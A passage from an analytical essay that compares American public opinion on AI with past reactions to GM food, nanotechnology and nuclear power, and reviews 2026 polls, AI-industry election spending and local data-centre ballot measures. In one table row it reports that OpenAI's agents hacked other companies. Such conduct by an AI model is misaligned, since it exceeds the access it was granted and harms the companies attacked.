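Kahan and his colleagues expected opinion to divide as people learned more about nanotechnology, but most people did not learn more. Their experiment is good evidence of how Americans in 2006 would have reacted to a short, balanced account of the technology. It could not show whether they would ever read one, because the 350 people in the information group paid attention at the researchers' request.

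The researchers expected sharper divisions in the real world than in their survey, because people choose news that suits their values. But people can also choose to read nothing on a subject, as nearly everyone did with nanotechnology. The prediction that a split was likely without a much greater effort to engage the public was therefore too strong. American science museums held yearly "NanoDays" events from 2008, but awareness was low and apparently falling in the years that followed, so public education is unlikely to have prevented one.

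Kahan later gave more weight to how the public first hears about a subject. In a 2013 article in *Science*, he compared two vaccines against sexually transmitted viruses that can cause cancer. American states had added the hepatitis B vaccine to their school requirements with little controversy, and parents mostly heard about it from their children's doctors. The manufacturer of the HPV vaccine lobbied states to require it for schoolgirls as soon as it was approved, so many parents first heard of it through a political fight, and opinion split along cultural lines.

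## How closely the histories fit AI

GM food and nanotechnology suggest different futures for public opinion on AI. On the nanotechnology path, most people never think much about the danger and politicians feel little pressure to act. On the GM path, people turn against the technology within a few years, governments pass strict laws, and the laws stay after the worry has faded. AI already gets too much attention to follow the nanotechnology path. The GM path fits better, especially on distrust, but Europeans gave up almost nothing by refusing GM food, while half of American adults now use chatbots and would have more to give up.

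| Feature | GM food in Europe, late 1990s | Nanotechnology, 2000s | AI in the United States, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public awareness | High after 1996 | Low throughout | High |
| Personal use | Mostly unknowing | Mostly unknowing | About half of adults knowingly use chatbots |
| Benefit the consumer can see | Almost none | Some, rarely credited to nanotechnology | Clear to many users |
| Visible accident | None, though BSE had damaged trust | A few reported injuries, soon forgotten | OpenAI's agents hacked other companies, with little public notice |
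| Who gives the warning | Campaigners and a few scientists | Campaigners and a few technologists | Campaigners, leading researchers and the heads of AI companies |
| Party alignment | Green parties opposed it, with allies elsewhere | Both American parties in favour | Leaders openly divided, voters partly so |
| Organised opposition | Large and experienced | Small | Growing, and strongest against data centres |
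| Ease of refusing the product | Easy once shops labelled or withdrew it | Hard, because few products carried labels | Easy to avoid chatbots, hard to avoid AI that employers and officials use |

### Indifference

Opinion on nanotechnology stayed mild largely because so few people formed one. But Americans have formed mostly unfavourable opinions of AI. In the latest Pew survey that Roser compares with four others, only 9% of respondents were more excited than concerned about AI.

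The public could still become indifferent to the risk of extinction in particular. People could go on using AI, complaining about electricity bills and worrying about their jobs while talk of catastrophe dies away, as talk of grey goo did. But grey goo lost its scientific backing early, whereas prominent AI researchers are still warning of catastrophe, and some have become more worried over time.

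### A fast turn, then a slow easing

Distrust and a lack of visible benefit turned the public against GM food. Distrust of AI companies is at least as strong, and three-quarters of Americans have little or no trust in the companies' leaders. In a Manila Times essay (2026), Ngaire Woods, dean of Oxford's Blavatnik School of Government, argues that trust in institutions affects whether people accept a technology more than scientific knowledge does. She notes that 39% of Americans trust their government to do what is right, compared with at least half of people in South Korea, India, Nigeria and Sweden, where AI is more popular. But she chose those four countries, and they differ from the United States in many other ways.

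Her evidence on GM food is weaker. She says the share of Americans who thought it safe fell from 37% in 2014 to 27% in 2020. The later survey let people answer that they didn't know enough to say, which probably accounts for much of the drop.

AI fits the GM food pattern less well when it comes to benefits, because many users find chatbots helpful. Europeans accepted GM medicines but rejected GM food, and Americans may likewise accept some uses of AI and reject others. They are already far more hopeful about AI in medical research than about its effect on the country. Lawmakers could treat GM medicines and GM food separately because they were different products. That is harder with AI, since the same model may help design a drug and break into a company's network.

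Data centres fit the GM pattern much better than chatbots do. A data centre's neighbours gain little from it and cannot opt out, and local officials can refuse permission, much as national governments in the EU could block GM crops. Gallup's *Americans Oppose AI Data Centers in Their Area* reports that in March 2026, 71% of Americans opposed having one built nearby, 48% strongly. Gallup uses the same wording to ask about nuclear power plants, which 53% opposed, and opposition to those has never passed 63% since Gallup began asking in 2001.

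Half of the opponents of data centres cited their use of water, energy and other resources, and only a minority cited concerns about AI itself. Such a movement could slow AI development even if few people feared a catastrophe. It could also collapse if companies paid for their own power and water, even though the most capable systems would be no safer. Unlike the GM campaign, which environmental groups started, the movement against data centres seems to have begun with residents. *American opposition to AI grows* (Alexander, 2026) quotes the Democratic pollster Anna Greenberg calling it "very much a bottom up, organic movement", with politicians lagging behind voters.

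Legislation has come more slowly for AI than it did for GM food. Less than three years passed between the arrival of GM soya in Europe and the moratorium, whereas nearly four years after ChatGPT's release, American candidates were still calling for comprehensive federal rules. One reason may be that supermarkets could remove GM ingredients without shoppers noticing, while daily users would notice if they lost their chatbots. AI may therefore not get a strict national law, and without one it would not reach the last stage of the GM path, in which the law outlasts the worry.

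### What accidents did to nuclear power

Neither GM food nor nanotechnology had a major accident, but nuclear power had several. In March 1979 a reactor at Three Mile Island partly melted down, less than two weeks after the release of *The China Syndrome*, a film about a cover-up at a nuclear plant. In April 1986 a reactor at Chernobyl, in Soviet Ukraine, exploded.

Resources' *Public Opinion and Nuclear Power Before and After Three Mile Island* reviews more than 40 American polls taken in the ten months after the first accident, including a series by the Harris polling firm. The table shows the Harris figures beside results from two older Gallup questions.

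| Question | Before Three Mile Island | Weeks after | By early 1980 | Two months after Chernobyl |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lead of supporters over opponents of building more plants (Harris) | 26 points | 1 point | 12 points | no figure |
| Want operations cut back until rules are stricter (Gallup) | 40% (1976) | 66% | 55% | 66% |
| Against a plant in their own area (Gallup) | 45% (1976) | 60% | no figure | 73% |

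Support for building plants fell sharply within weeks and then recovered nearly half the lost ground, though unevenly. Supporters were 19 points ahead by August, but opponents briefly took the lead in the autumn, when a presidential commission published its report on the accident. An official inquiry can evidently revive alarm months later by putting the accident back in the news.

Gallup's figures on local plants probably exaggerate the accident's effect, because its earlier poll was almost three years old. Harris had found 56% opposed to a local plant in October 1978, and a CBS News/New York Times poll found virtually no change just after the accident. The share calling nuclear plants very or somewhat safe also changed little, from 64% before the accident to 67% after it, perhaps because nobody had died and some people thought the safety systems had worked.

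Accounts of the longer effect differ. The sociologist Eugene Rosa wrote in *Public Acceptance of Nuclear Power* that Three Mile Island left Americans ambivalent and that Chernobyl turned a large majority against nuclear power. In March 1999, 60% opposed building more plants and 26% were in favour. But according to IEEE Spectrum's *Pragmatic Concerns Fuel Nuclear Support*, Rosa's analysis of 26 years of polls showed that opposition grew strongly in the early 1980s, mostly in step with the build-up of nuclear weapons in Europe, and that Chernobyl had little effect.

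Bisconti Research's *Talking about Nuclear Power Plant Safety* also dates the main fall in support to about three years after Three Mile Island, and attributes it to energy shortages dropping off the public agenda. The nuclear industry's trade association set up Bisconti's survey programme, so the firm's clients would prefer findings that accidents matter little. Even so, both accounts put much of the decline in years without a major accident.

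The recovery took decades and was not steady. Gallup's *Nuclear Energy Support Near Record High in U.S* reports that 57% of Americans favoured using nuclear energy in 1994. Opinion was evenly split in 2001, support reached 62% in 2010, a majority was opposed in 2016, and support was back at 61% in 2025. Gallup links the 2016 low to cheap petrol. Pew Research Center's *Support for expanding nuclear power is up in both parties since 2020* reports that support for building more plants rose from 43% in 2020 to 59% in 2025, with gains of about 15 points in each party. Those figures come from the same survey series that Pew uses for AI.

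People who favoured more nuclear power most often said that it was clean. Among opponents, 44% still gave safety as their main reason. Many Americans seem to have found a benefit that outweighs the risk, as Gaskell's account of GM medicine would predict. AI is adding to demand for nuclear power, and technology companies want to restart a reactor at Three Mile Island to supply their data centres.

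The industry has not recovered along with opinion. Rosa noted in 2001 that nobody had ordered an American reactor since 1978. The number in operation fell from 111 in 1990 to 94 in 2025. High construction costs are an important reason, so public fear is not the only cause. But companies plan power plants decades ahead, so a few years of hostility at the wrong time may affect the industry long after the hostility ends.

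If AI follows nuclear power, support would fall sharply within weeks of a frightening accident and perhaps recover half the loss within a year. Demands for stricter rules might last longer, as demands for stricter nuclear rules were still 15 points higher in 1980 than in 1976. The reaction would also vary by country. Resources' *The Accident Heard Around the World* reports that Three Mile Island greatly increased opposition to nuclear power in Canada and Sweden, made little difference in Japan and West Germany, and if anything reduced opposition in France, although 76% of the French thought the accident serious or worse.

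Polls taken after an accident would need careful reading. Resources found that pollsters could move opposition to new nuclear plants by 40 points by changing how much assurance about safety they put in the question. At least two-thirds approved of a temporary halt to new plants until safety questions were answered, but only about a quarter objected to new licences if the government insisted on better standards. Both answers are reasonable, and campaigners on each side could quote the one that supported their case.

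### What has no precedent

Developers of earlier technologies did not usually warn that their own products might kill everyone. Cohen and Lichter report in *Nuclear Power* that most scientific experts kept supporting nuclear power while the public turned against it. Nearly nine in ten American scientists thought GM food was safe. Officials could answer public fears by pointing to the experts. They cannot do that with AI, even though most specialists are optimistic, because some of the best-known researchers and executives warn of catastrophe. Kasperson and colleagues would expect such a dispute to increase worry.

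The closest precedent for AI companies' warnings may be the scientists who built the first atomic bombs and then founded the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* to warn about them. Charlie Harrison, who has taken part in AI protests, suggested this comparison in a forum comment as charlieh943. But those scientists were warning about a weapon that governments owned, while AI companies sell the public the product they warn about, which makes it easier to suspect them of advertising.

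People have also never used a technology so widely while distrusting it so much. *Media Monitor* (2026), summarizing an article in *MIT Technology Review*, reports that ChatGPT reached a billion monthly users in May 2026 and that a quarter of American adults, more than 60 million people, use some chatbot every day. Many of the users must also be critics. Social media is the best precedent. In 2022, 64% of Americans said social media had been bad for democracy, the highest share in the 27 countries surveyed, yet most of them kept using it.

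Finally, AI products keep changing. The GM soya that Europeans worried about in 1996 was much the same crop ten years later, so each year without illness was some evidence that it was safe. An AI company may replace its best model within months, and a harmless year with one model is much weaker evidence about a more capable successor. Familiarity may therefore reassure people less than it did with GM food. An accident might also frighten them for a shorter time if companies could plausibly say they had withdrawn the model responsible.

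### Published comparisons

Harrison made the most detailed case for the GM analogy in *Go Mobilize?*, after 70 to 80 hours of reading and a survey of six historians. Harrison chose GM food mainly because campaigners won in Europe without a clear disaster to point to. BSE and Dolly the sheep helped turn opinion against GM crops, though neither had any logical connection to them. If AI follows the same pattern, a backlash could start with something unrelated to catastrophe, such as a jump in electricity prices. Harrison also found that small protests could have large effects when journalists were already interested in the subject.

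Harrison nevertheless thought in 2023 that protesters were unlikely to win a pause soon, mainly because they had few political allies. That has changed somewhat, since candidates in both American parties now want to slow AI development or the building of data centres. But governments see AI as a contest with China, which was never true of GM food, and a lasting pause might need an international treaty. AI also seems less like an offence against nature, so a campaign would need a different slogan from "Frankenfood". Harrison also considers the concerns about AI more credible than those about GM food, so the analogy is about how campaigns succeed, not whether campaigners are right.

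Supporters of the nanotechnology comparison mostly want governments to handle AI the way they handled nanotechnology. In The Conversation's *Navigating the risks and benefits of AI*, Andrew Maynard, who worked on the American government's nanotechnology safety programme, and Sean Dudley credit its success to early discussions with a wide range of experts, campaigners and members of the public. They complained in 2023 that AI policy was leaving such people out.

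Nerlich (2018), who studies the language of science, is less sure that the discussions helped. She notes that the expected outcry never came, "despite of (or because of)" all the public engagement, and that general awareness never rose. If the discussions did help, they probably did so by satisfying campaign groups that would otherwise have raised the alarm. It is far too late for that to keep AI out of the news.

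The essay *Artificial Debates* compares AI with the internet and social media instead. Opinion of those technologies was favourable for years before it soured, whereas about half of Americans were more concerned than excited about AI within a year of ChatGPT's release. The essay predicts that an opportunistic party will build a movement around banning AI. It argues that wide use offers little protection against a ban, since the United States banned alcohol for 13 years even though many people enjoyed it. It also cites a British survey in which two groups strongly hostile to AI made up 45% of adults, but offers no evidence that hostile people would base their votes on AI. Few American voters currently rank AI among their top concerns.

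Some researchers doubt that AI will follow the older pattern. Battiston and colleagues argue from their experiment that technologies with very uncertain and unequal effects may not polarise voters as past economic shocks did. *Artificial Intelligence as Political Antagonism* analyses 1.1 million comments on French television news videos on YouTube between March 2022 and May 2024, comparing those about AI with those about nuclear technology, electric cars and climate change. It found little sign of a distinct public organised around AI, and much of the anger was aimed at elites and institutions. YouTube commenters are an unusual sample, and the data end more than two years before the warnings of September 2026. If the finding still holds, opposition to AI may rise and fall with general anger at people in power, and an AI accident would matter less than nuclear accidents did.

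### Predicting from chosen cases

Writers looking for precedents tend to choose controversial technologies and leave out the many that people accepted without controversy. In *Public Opinion Toward AI*, for example, Zhang names GM food, nuclear power and vaccines as cases in which the public shaped policy. Harrison (2023), in *Efficacy of AI Activism*, looked at a wider set of protest movements, but spent only two to four hours on each and warns that important factors may be missing.

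Three cases are also too few to show which features matter. If each of the eight features in the first table were either present or absent, there would be 256 possible combinations, and GM food, nanotechnology and nuclear power cover three of them. Nobody can tell from these cases whether Europeans rejected GM food because it offered them no benefit, because they distrusted officials after BSE, or because Greenpeace was good at campaigning. GM food also fared differently in Spain and Greece, so features of the technology cannot be the whole explanation.

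Forecasters have made this mistake before, with nanotechnology. A former member of the US government's nanotechnology programme, writing for the World Economic Forum (2016), recalls that people in the programme were deeply concerned that the novel *Prey* would destroy public trust, and says the fears proved largely unfounded.

The AI column of the table would have looked different in 2021, when few people had knowingly used a chatbot, party leaders were not arguing about AI, and no company head was warning voters about extinction. AI would then have resembled nanotechnology, and a forecaster might well have predicted public indifference, but concern jumped two years later.

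## Tests of policy support: trade-offs, campaigns and votes

Concern about AI affects policy only if people want governments to act on it, and still do once they know the trade-offs. In early 2026, the Annenberg Public Policy Center found that 65% of American adults thought the government had done too little to regulate AI, while 8% thought it had done too much. Even among people who expected AI to be very good for the country, 43% said the government had done too little. In September, 86% told the Quinnipiac University Poll that AI companies should have to meet independent safety standards "even if it slows down AI development". In an AP-NORC poll the same month, 64% said AI was developing too fast, as did 54% of Republicans (Labow, 2026, *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*).

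Support shrinks as the proposed measure becomes more drastic. In Politico's September poll, 48% backed an outright pause. Quinnipiac asked people which of four policies on the pace of development came closest to their own view. Slowing down was the choice of 47%, while 30% chose stopping work on powerful systems until somebody can evaluate their safety.

In April 2023, 69% of Americans told YouGov that they supported a six-month pause on some kinds of AI development. Comparing that figure with the 48% cannot show whether support for a pause has risen or fallen since, because a short pause on "some kinds" of development is a milder proposal than an outright pause, and the two pollsters recruited different people. The YouGov question also mentioned the open letter and the technology leaders who had signed it, which may have encouraged people to agree, but this is unlikely to explain most of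 the difference. In YouGov's second poll that month, describing the letter raised support by only a few points, to 61%, and with about 330 people reading each version, a gap that small could easily be chance.

### Putting a price on caution

The usual argument against strict rules in the United States is that China would take the lead in AI. Several pollsters have included that risk, or a similar one, in their questions. Fox News asked voters to choose between careful development and rapid development to stay ahead of countries like China (Balara, *Voters say go slow on AI development*, 2025). The polling firm Change Research asked 2,702 registered voters about stricter rules that might give China the lead (Swartz, *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)*, 2026). Blue Rose Research set help for workers who lose their jobs to AI against helping American companies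 to outcompete the world (*AI Is Colliding With America's Affordability Crisis*, 2026). Politico asked whether it was acceptable to slow down and perhaps fall behind, according to Goddard.

| Cost named in the question | Source of the result | Date | Chose caution | Chose speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slower AI development | Quinnipiac University Poll | September 2026 | 86% | 9% |
| Not racing to stay ahead of China | Balara | December 2025 | about 80% | about 20% |
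| Lower profits for technology companies | Blue Rose Research | March 2026 | 58% | 20% |
| China may take the lead | Swartz | April 2026 | a majority | a minority |
| Falling behind other countries | Goddard | September 2026 | split | split |

Most people chose caution in four of the five polls, but the questions differed in how much they asked people to give up for it. Almost anyone can favour "careful" development, because they can imagine a careful country that also wins. Politico asked people to accept both a slowdown and the chance of losing ground, and opinion divided. In the poll by Blue Rose Research, which works for Democrats, the competitiveness option had companies profiting while they eliminated American jobs. Few people would find that attractive, yet 22% were still not sure.

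Warnings about losing the AI lead to China may also be less persuasive to the public than to politicians, because most Americans do not think their country is ahead. Pew Research Center's *What Americans think about the global AI race* (2026) found that 12% thought the United States was more advanced in AI, 36% thought China was, and a third were not sure. In the same survey, 43% called American leadership in AI extremely or very important, a share that varied by party (54% of Republicans, 34% of Democrats) and age (56% of people over 65, 26% of those under 30). Fortune reported that in the AP-NORC poll, about eight in ten adults rated keeping AI under human control extremely or very important, while slightly under half said the same of competing with China.

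Swartz found that in March 2025 a majority of voters wanted to keep America's lead and slow China's progress, and a majority also wanted stricter rules at home even if they made American companies less competitive. More Republicans supported regulation than opposed it, even though the question mentioned the harm to the country's lead. But neither Change Research nor the other pollsters randomly assigned some respondents to read about this trade-off and others not to, so nobody can tell from these results how many points the China argument takes off support.

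### What the alternative is

Changing the alternative to a ban can affect support for the ban more than attaching a drawback to it. The AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026) reports a June 2026 survey that asked 1,007 likely voters to choose between pairs of policies, with the strongest objection attached to most options. One option was a ban on companies building AI systems more powerful than today's until research proved them safe. Another was mandatory standards, including safeguards against AI that helps people make biological weapons or escapes human control.

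| Choice | Chose the first | Chose the second |
|---|---|---|
| Mandatory standards or no regulation | 78% | 8% |
| Mandatory standards or a temporary ban on more powerful AI | 66% | 21% |
| A temporary ban on more powerful AI or no regulation | 63% | 17% |
| A ban on local data centres or data centres with no AI rules | 57% | 21% |
| A ban on local data centres or data centres with AI safeguards | 38% | 47% |

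Support for the ban on more powerful AI was 63% when the alternative was no regulation, but 21% when the alternative was mandatory standards. A campaigner for the ban and an AI company could each quote the figure that suits them as proof of what Americans want. Most respondents seem to have wanted some firm rule, and many chose the ban only when no milder rule was on offer.

The same survey shows how much the question format matters. When asked simply to agree or disagree, 82% agreed that companies should not build AI smarter than humans until they can demonstrate control. Only 21% preferred a temporary ban, which is a similar policy, to standards. The wording may explain part of the gap, since "smarter than humans" describes a more distant system than "more powerful than today's". People also tend to agree with a statement when agreeing is easy and they are offered no alternative.

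The sample came from opt-in panels, and the institute campaigns for regulation, so its exact percentages deserve some caution. Comparisons between questions are more reliable because the same people answered them all.

### Hearing the other side

Experiments that give people arguments against regulation have produced much smaller changes. In YouGov's April 2023 poll, adding the critics' reply hardly changed support for a pause. The optimistic statement that Battiston and colleagues tested lowered support for political intervention by less than three points, and the American mock article on AI's benefits did not reduce support for federal regulation.

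Support for some kind of AI regulation seems fairly resistant to a single counterargument. In the AI Impacts pilot, by contrast, more than half of a small group lowered their estimate of the danger after reading arguments on both sides. People may still want regulation after they become less worried about extinction, because they also worry about jobs and children and distrust the companies.

These experiments are a weak guide to a real campaign, in which voters see the same advertisement many times and opponents can attack a bill's details. California's measure on labelling genetically modified food led by 36 points before its opponents began their main advertising, but lost. Opponents of a proposed pause could attack many details, such as which systems it covered, who would decide when it ended, and what would happen in other countries. None of the experiments described here tested a detailed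 law on advanced AI against a well-funded opponent.

### Money in the midterms

The elections of 3 November 2026 tested some of this support. Democrats won control of Congress, flipping more than 40 seats in the House of Representatives. AI companies and their critics had spent heavily through super PACs, committees that can raise and spend unlimited sums on elections if they do not coordinate with candidates.

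Estimates of total spending differ. Gage (2026), in *The AI factions*, counts $72.3 million up to 6 November, of which $27.9 million came from groups that want light regulation and $44.4 million from groups that want stricter rules or oppose the industry's influence. Stan (2026), in *AI super PACs' biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*, cites a tracker's total of $79 million across 68 seats. On Gage's count, the industry's critics spent more, but much of their money also came from the industry, since Anthropic gave $40 million to the non-profit behind one of the networks.

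| Network | What it wants | Main donors | Record in the general election |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leading the Future | Light rules, and one national law that overrides state laws | Investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz; Greg Brockman of OpenAI and his wife Anna | Lost all three competitive races it picked; won mostly in safe seats |
| Public First | Binding safety rules for the leading companies | Anthropic and some of its staff | Four Democrats won; four of five Republicans lost |
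| Guardrails Alliance and Tomorrow Together | To make AI companies' money a liability for candidates | AI workers, teachers' unions and Democratic donors | All 11 candidates they opposed lost |

All 11 targeted candidates lost, but this is weak evidence of a verdict on the industry, because ten of them were Republicans in a year when Republicans lost almost everywhere. Gage warns that the effect of the money is hard to separate from the Democratic wave. Public First's results suggest that party mattered more. It backed candidates of both parties who favoured safety rules, and its Democrats won while most of its Republicans lost. In one Florida district, it supported the Republican, who lost to Jared Moskowitz, the Democrat supported by Leading the Future. The wave cannot explain the defeat of the remaining target, Jimmy Gomez, a Democrat from California, but one race is too few to support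 a conclusion.

All the candidates in a primary election belong to the same party, which removes the party difference between them. In June, Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million against Alex Bores in a Democratic primary in New York. Bores had helped write the state's law on advanced AI, and Public First spent about $15 million to support him. He came second to Micah Lasher, who also campaigned on AI safety, so neither side got the result it wanted.

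Overall win rates are a poor measure of influence, because a committee can give small sums to candidates who are certain to win. Fairshake, a cryptocurrency network, boasted of winning 92% of its races. *How crypto and AI lost the midterms* (White, 2026) shows that it won all 74 races in which its candidate was the clear or likely favourite and 10 of the 18 competitive ones. White's headline total of $250 million combines the cryptocurrency and AI industries, and about $170 million of it came from cryptocurrency groups. In White's earlier count, *Crypto and AI's $250 million election goes sideways* (2026), the two industries together had lost nine of the 12 competitive races called by the morning after the vote.

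AI companies learned that their support could hurt the candidates they backed. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) reported before the vote that the companies' committees were changing tactics as they faced a backlash from both parties. Sam Altman said in October that AI money in politics was clearly not working. In South Carolina, two committees linked to Leading the Future spent $4.8 million on the Republican Senate candidate, Darline Graham. Her opponent, Annie Andrews, called her "Data Center Darline" and won.

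### Votes on data centres

Voters also decided 41 local ballot measures on data centres in ten states, and went against the industry on every measure except one in Harwood, North Dakota. Ohio had 21 of the measures (Trapnell, 2026, *Map shows how data center measures fared across 10 states*). Some Ohio towns banned data centres that use more than 25 megawatts of power, and others banned them completely. Illinois voters decided seven measures, some of which were only advisory.

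The reasons voters gave had little to do with dangerous AI. Trapnell lists water, electricity and land use, noise from cooling systems and generators, and pressure on the power grid. Betz (2026), in *Data centers were on the ballot, and voters sent unmistakable message*, also emphasises electricity bills and local control. A town that banned data centres for these reasons might also have banned a warehouse or a steelworks.

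The 40 out of 41 result also exaggerates how united the country is. Measures usually reach the ballot in places where organised residents want them, and those residents then campaign for them. Voters were also choosing between a restriction and the existing rules. In the AI Policy Institute's survey, support for a local ban fell by 19 points when the alternative was a data centre with safeguards. Those safeguards concerned AI safety and jobs, so an offer of cheaper electricity might have a larger or smaller effect.

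Still, opposition reaches well beyond these towns. CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026) reports that large majorities of voters nationally opposed a data centre in their own community. Most Republicans also opposed one, but they still voted mainly for Republican candidates. As Lenz's research would suggest, their view of this issue did not decide their vote.

### Mandate or side issue

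Some observers read the election as a mandate to restrain AI. In NBC's exit poll, 56% of voters called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor in their vote. *The AI Election* (2026), by Tech Oversight, which campaigns against the power of big technology companies, counted 136 races for Congress or governor in which advertisements called for holding those companies to account, compared with two advertisements in the elections from 2020 to 2024. It argues that campaigns test their messages before paying to broadcast them, so that many campaigns are unlikely to have all made the same mistake. PBS News' *Opposition to AI data centers in the midterms foreshadows tougher regulations ahead* (2026) notes that Democrats with hard-line positions on data centres won the governorships of Texas, Ohio and Georgia, which Republicans had long controlled. Merchant's *A generative election* (2026) counts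 data centres, AI and the technology oligarchs among the election's biggest losers.

Other evidence suggests AI played a smaller part in the result. Just before the election, an NBC poll found that 3% of voters named AI data centres as the most important issue facing the country. Reason's *It was a data center election after all* (2026) concedes that Democrats who led their advertising with data centres tended to do worse than those who did not. Reason, a libertarian magazine that supports building data centres, suggests that Republicans had also turned against data centres, which left Democrats with less of a contrast to advertise. Campaigns in difficult districts may also have been more likely to try the message, which would make it look ineffective even if it helped.

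The 56% and the 3% can both be accurate, because voters in an exit poll are shown the issue and can call several issues major, while the NBC question in October allowed one answer. The Argument's poll found the same kind of gap on extinction between prompted concern and salience. The 3% also understates the issue's influence, because a voter angry about electricity prices would probably have named the cost of living.

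Neither poll measured fear of catastrophe. Reason and CBS News both say the exit-poll questions were about AI data centres, so a voter could call data centres a crucial factor without having any opinion on whether advanced AI might escape control. Tech Oversight found that some candidates warned of AI's dangers, but that most of the advertisements linked technology companies to the cost of living or to corruption in Washington. *Data Centers Were on the Ballot Across the US, and They Lost* (Ruddock, 2026) reports that in Texas, James Talarico promised to end a tax exemption for data centres worth a projected $3.3 billion, and Gina Hinojosa called for a moratorium on building them. A local organiser told Ruddock that rural voters were angry because the people closing their schools were also giving billions to data centres.

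The election is therefore good evidence that many voters dislike AI companies and do not want to pay for their data centres, but weak evidence of what voters think about extinction, which was on the ballot only through candidates who held many other positions. A legislator who wins on electricity prices may still be willing to vote for safety rules that most constituents also favour, but can satisfy those constituents by making data centres pay for their own power.

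### Why support lasts or fades

Public agreement with a policy is a poor guide to whether it will pass, because politicians mostly respond to issues that could lose them votes. In January 2026 Blue Rose Research ranked AI 29th of 39 issues in importance to voters, though it had risen more than any other issue in a year. Direct experience of AI may raise its importance further. The Argument found that voters opposed a ban on automation in most industries but not in software engineering and manufacturing, the two already most exposed to AI. Data centres became a voting issue in the same way, because people could see the electricity bills and building sites.

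Enacting a policy can also reduce demand for it. In 1995 the American political scientist Christopher Wlezien compared the public to a thermostat, because people ask for more of a policy when government does less than they want, and for less once it has acted. In 1980, for example, most Americans thought their country spent too little on defence, but after President Reagan's large increases most no longer did.

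Annenberg's question is of this kind because it asks whether the government has done too little. Of every 100 adults, 65 say too little, 26 about right and 8 too much. Suppose Congress passed a law on testing advanced AI that satisfied 30 of the 65. If nobody changed their mind about how much regulation they wanted, 35 would still say too little and 30 would say about right. The 26 who liked things as they were would join the 8 who already thought the government did too much, making 34. A pollster would find that demand for more regulation had almost halved and opposition had quadrupled. Commentators could easily mistake this for a backlash, although nobody had become less afraid of AI.

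In the thermostatic model of public opinion, a new law reduces demand for more regulation only if voters notice it. Many may not notice a law that requires companies to test their models, since 30% of likely voters could not say in September whether Trump put safety or innovation first. Demand for regulation might then stay high, giving legislators a reason to pass more. A ban on a planned data centre is much easier to notice, so demand for further bans may fall sooner.

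Organised groups are less likely than the public to lose interest. A company that stands to gain billions from light regulation will keep lobbying after voters, who each have only a small stake in the outcome, have moved on. Leading the Future ended the campaign with more than $20 million unspent and says it is preparing for 2028. Supporters of safety rules are better organised than consumers usually are because they have the backing of a rich company, Anthropic. But Anthropic also has commercial interests, and its support could end if those changed. Opponents of data centres need less money because each of them has something of their own to protect, such as a quiet street.

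### What has become law

By early December 2026, Congress had passed no general law on the safety of advanced AI. A 2025 California law and a later New York law, which Bores helped write, require the largest developers to publish safety plans and report serious incidents. Scott Wiener, who wrote the California law, won a seat in the House in November with support from Public First. The European Union's AI Act, passed in 2024, requires the makers of the most capable general models to assess and reduce serious risks. None of these laws stops a company from building a more powerful system. Voters have imposed some of their toughest restrictions through local bans on data centres, but companies can still build elsewhere.

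The Congress that takes office in January 2027 will have more members who campaigned against the AI industry. But the president opposes slowing AI development and can veto its bills, and overriding a veto takes a two-thirds vote in both houses. Popular support for regulation may therefore have to last at least until the next presidential election to produce a strong federal law.

A law needs much less support to survive than to pass. Repealing it takes a new majority, officials' jobs depend on it, and companies have already paid to comply. For these reasons, the European rules on genetically modified crops have lasted more than 20 years, long after most people stopped thinking about them. Residents of Edgewater, Florida, gave their ban on data centres similar protection in November by writing it into the city's charter.

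Congress can override state laws on AI, as it did Vermont's labelling law for genetically modified food within weeks of its taking effect. Leading the Future wants a national AI law that would override state laws in the same way. In the AI Policy Institute's survey, only 16% of voters would bar states from regulating AI, while half would let states act until Congress passes its own rules. But letting states act only until then would still allow a weak federal law to replace stronger state laws, which is much the same outcome food companies got in 2016.

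A pause would be least protected if it had an end date. It would expire unless supporters found the votes to renew it, perhaps at a time when the public was thinking about something else, so opponents would not need a majority to repeal it.
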